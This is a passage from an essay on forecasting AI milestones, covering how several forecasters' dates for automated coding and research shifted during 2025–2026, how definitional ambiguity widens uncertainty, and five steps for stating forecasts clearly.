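Readers who ignore the milestone column can badly misjudge the size of a change. Kokotajlo's medians for TED-AI and AC each moved by about a year and a half between January and April 2026, but comparing his January TED-AI date with his April AC date suggests a move of two and a half years. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained the change mainly by faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

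Forecast dates for even a single milestone have moved both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved almost three years later during 2025, and the group's November forecast puts it back close to where he started. His median for AGI moved further over a longer period, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

Agreeing on a definition doesn't produce agreement on a date, either. These are the three forecasts for the AC in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*:

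| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are five months apart, the medians a little over two years, and the late dates 40 years. In notes for the AI Futures Project, Lifland guesses that the biggest cause of his disagreement with Kokotajlo, among considerations outside the model, is "a pure vibes-level difference" about whether progress in coding agents leads to the AC in 2027 or 2028. A better-worded definition of the AC can't settle that difference.

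### A result with less than a 4% chance

By November all the group's forecasters expected SAR in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Most of the change came from METR's study of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

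They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Steady growth in research taste at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
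| Staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

Every row uses the same milestone, so the 16-month gap between the earliest and latest dates comes entirely from differences in method. The dates are also less independent than they look, because nearly all the methods rely on information about a single company.

The February date needs particular caution. To get it, the group discarded every simulation that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up. With Kokotajlo's settings, this removed more than 96% of them. In the median remaining simulation, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026. If the acceleration really comes from something the model leaves out, the remaining simulations match the speed-up for the wrong reason and may predict 2027 poorly. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 gave later dates. Lifland and colleagues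 looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

A surprise of this size should make a forecaster trust the model less as well as changing the date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone was 80% confident in a model that gave the result a 4% chance, and kept the other 20% for unknown alternatives that gave it a 30% chance on average. Afterwards, confidence in the model should be:

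(0.8 × 0.04) ÷ [(0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.3)] = 35%

The surprise might also be smaller than it seems. At the low end of METR's range, AI would have sped up progress only about 1.24-fold. This is a reason to give a wide range of dates, but not to dismiss the update, since the estimate could equally be too low. Mowshowitz takes roughly this position, putting the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He also thinks that people who moved their dates so much in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were going.

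### Averaging over three meanings

Sometimes a forecaster has to answer a question without knowing what the person asking it means. Suppose someone asks when AI research will be "automated", which is equally likely to mean 90%, 99% or 99.9% automation. The simplified version of Kwa's model puts these at 2029.0, 2031.9 and 2034.6. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the forecaster's uncertainty about each date is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, although most real forecasts are skewed.

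For any one meaning, the likeliest 12 months run from a quarter of a standard deviation before the centre to a quarter after it, and hold 19.7% of the probability. For the mixture, the likeliest 12 months are centred on early 2032. The three curves put 5.9%, 19.6% and 9.5% of their probability there, so the mixture's share is:

(5.9% + 19.6% + 9.5%) ÷ 3 = 11.7%

| Meaning of "automated" | Centre | Chance in the likeliest 12 months | Chance by the end of 2030 |
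|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2029.0 | 20% | 84% |
| 99% | 2031.9 | 20% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 2034.6 | 20% | 4% |
| Mixture of all three | 2031.8 | 12% | 40% |

The middle 80% of the probability spans about five years for a single meaning and about eight years, from autumn 2027 to autumn 2035, for the mixture of meanings. The mixture's median is almost the same as the median for 99% automation, so publishing only "late 2031" would hide the uncertainty about the definition.

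It is possible to work out how much of the uncertainty comes from the wording. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, has one part from within each meaning and another from the distance between their centres:

total variance = 2² + 5.2 = 9.2, so the standard deviation is 3.0 years

More than half of the variance comes from not knowing what "automated" means. If better data halved the uncertainty about each date, the standard deviation would fall from 3.0 years to 2.5. Asking the person what they meant takes about a minute and would cut it to 2.0.

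The mixture is appropriate only when someone can't find out which meaning is intended. Its 40% chance by the end of 2030 isn't a good estimate for any of the three meanings, and a reader who cares about 90% automation would greatly underestimate how likely it is by then. Publishing the separate estimates of 84%, 33% and 4% is nearly always better.

### Writing the forecast down

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems in five steps.

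1. Fix the wording, and publish the full definition with the date. A name isn't enough, since even "SAR" changed its meaning during 2026. Precise numbers don't help if the event is vague. After METR's study, Lifland said he was worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Readers immediately asked whether he meant that people couldn't shut AI down, that they would gradually lose influence, or that they would all be dead.

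2. Forecast several milestones, including one that should come earlier than the milestone of interest and one that should come later. This gives readers the gaps as well as the dates, and exposes mistakes. If every TED-AI would also qualify as an AC, for example, TED-AI can't have the higher probability by any given year. It can also change how forecasters see themselves. A commenter on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then compared the milestones more carefully and found that he was close to Lifland on both the AC and TED-AI.

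3. Give a range, such as the dates with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Because the form of the question can double the wait, it is worth asking both "by what year is there a 50% chance?" and "what is the chance by 2030?", then reconciling the answers. The range should also allow for the model being wrong. Halstead's model gave the AC a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, as the full text of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. Readers need both ends of the range. Mowshowitz rejects plans that assume more time than 2027 allows, but also plans that have no fallback if nothing decisive happens that year.

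4. State the conditions. The AI Futures Project now assumes that nobody slows development down, while the question about tasks in the 2023 survey assumed no major disruption to science. A reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to add the chance that the condition fails, and can do so only if the forecaster has stated it.

5. Say in advance what would change the estimate, and by how much. Kokotajlo does this by comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's speed, the AC arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. The evidence has to be something the forecaster would really act on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that some people expect human-level AI to arrive late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, and others because they don't think benchmarks measure the right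 thing. A record score should move the first kind of forecaster a long way. The second kind should name something else, such as a company's research continuing at full speed while its staff are on holiday.
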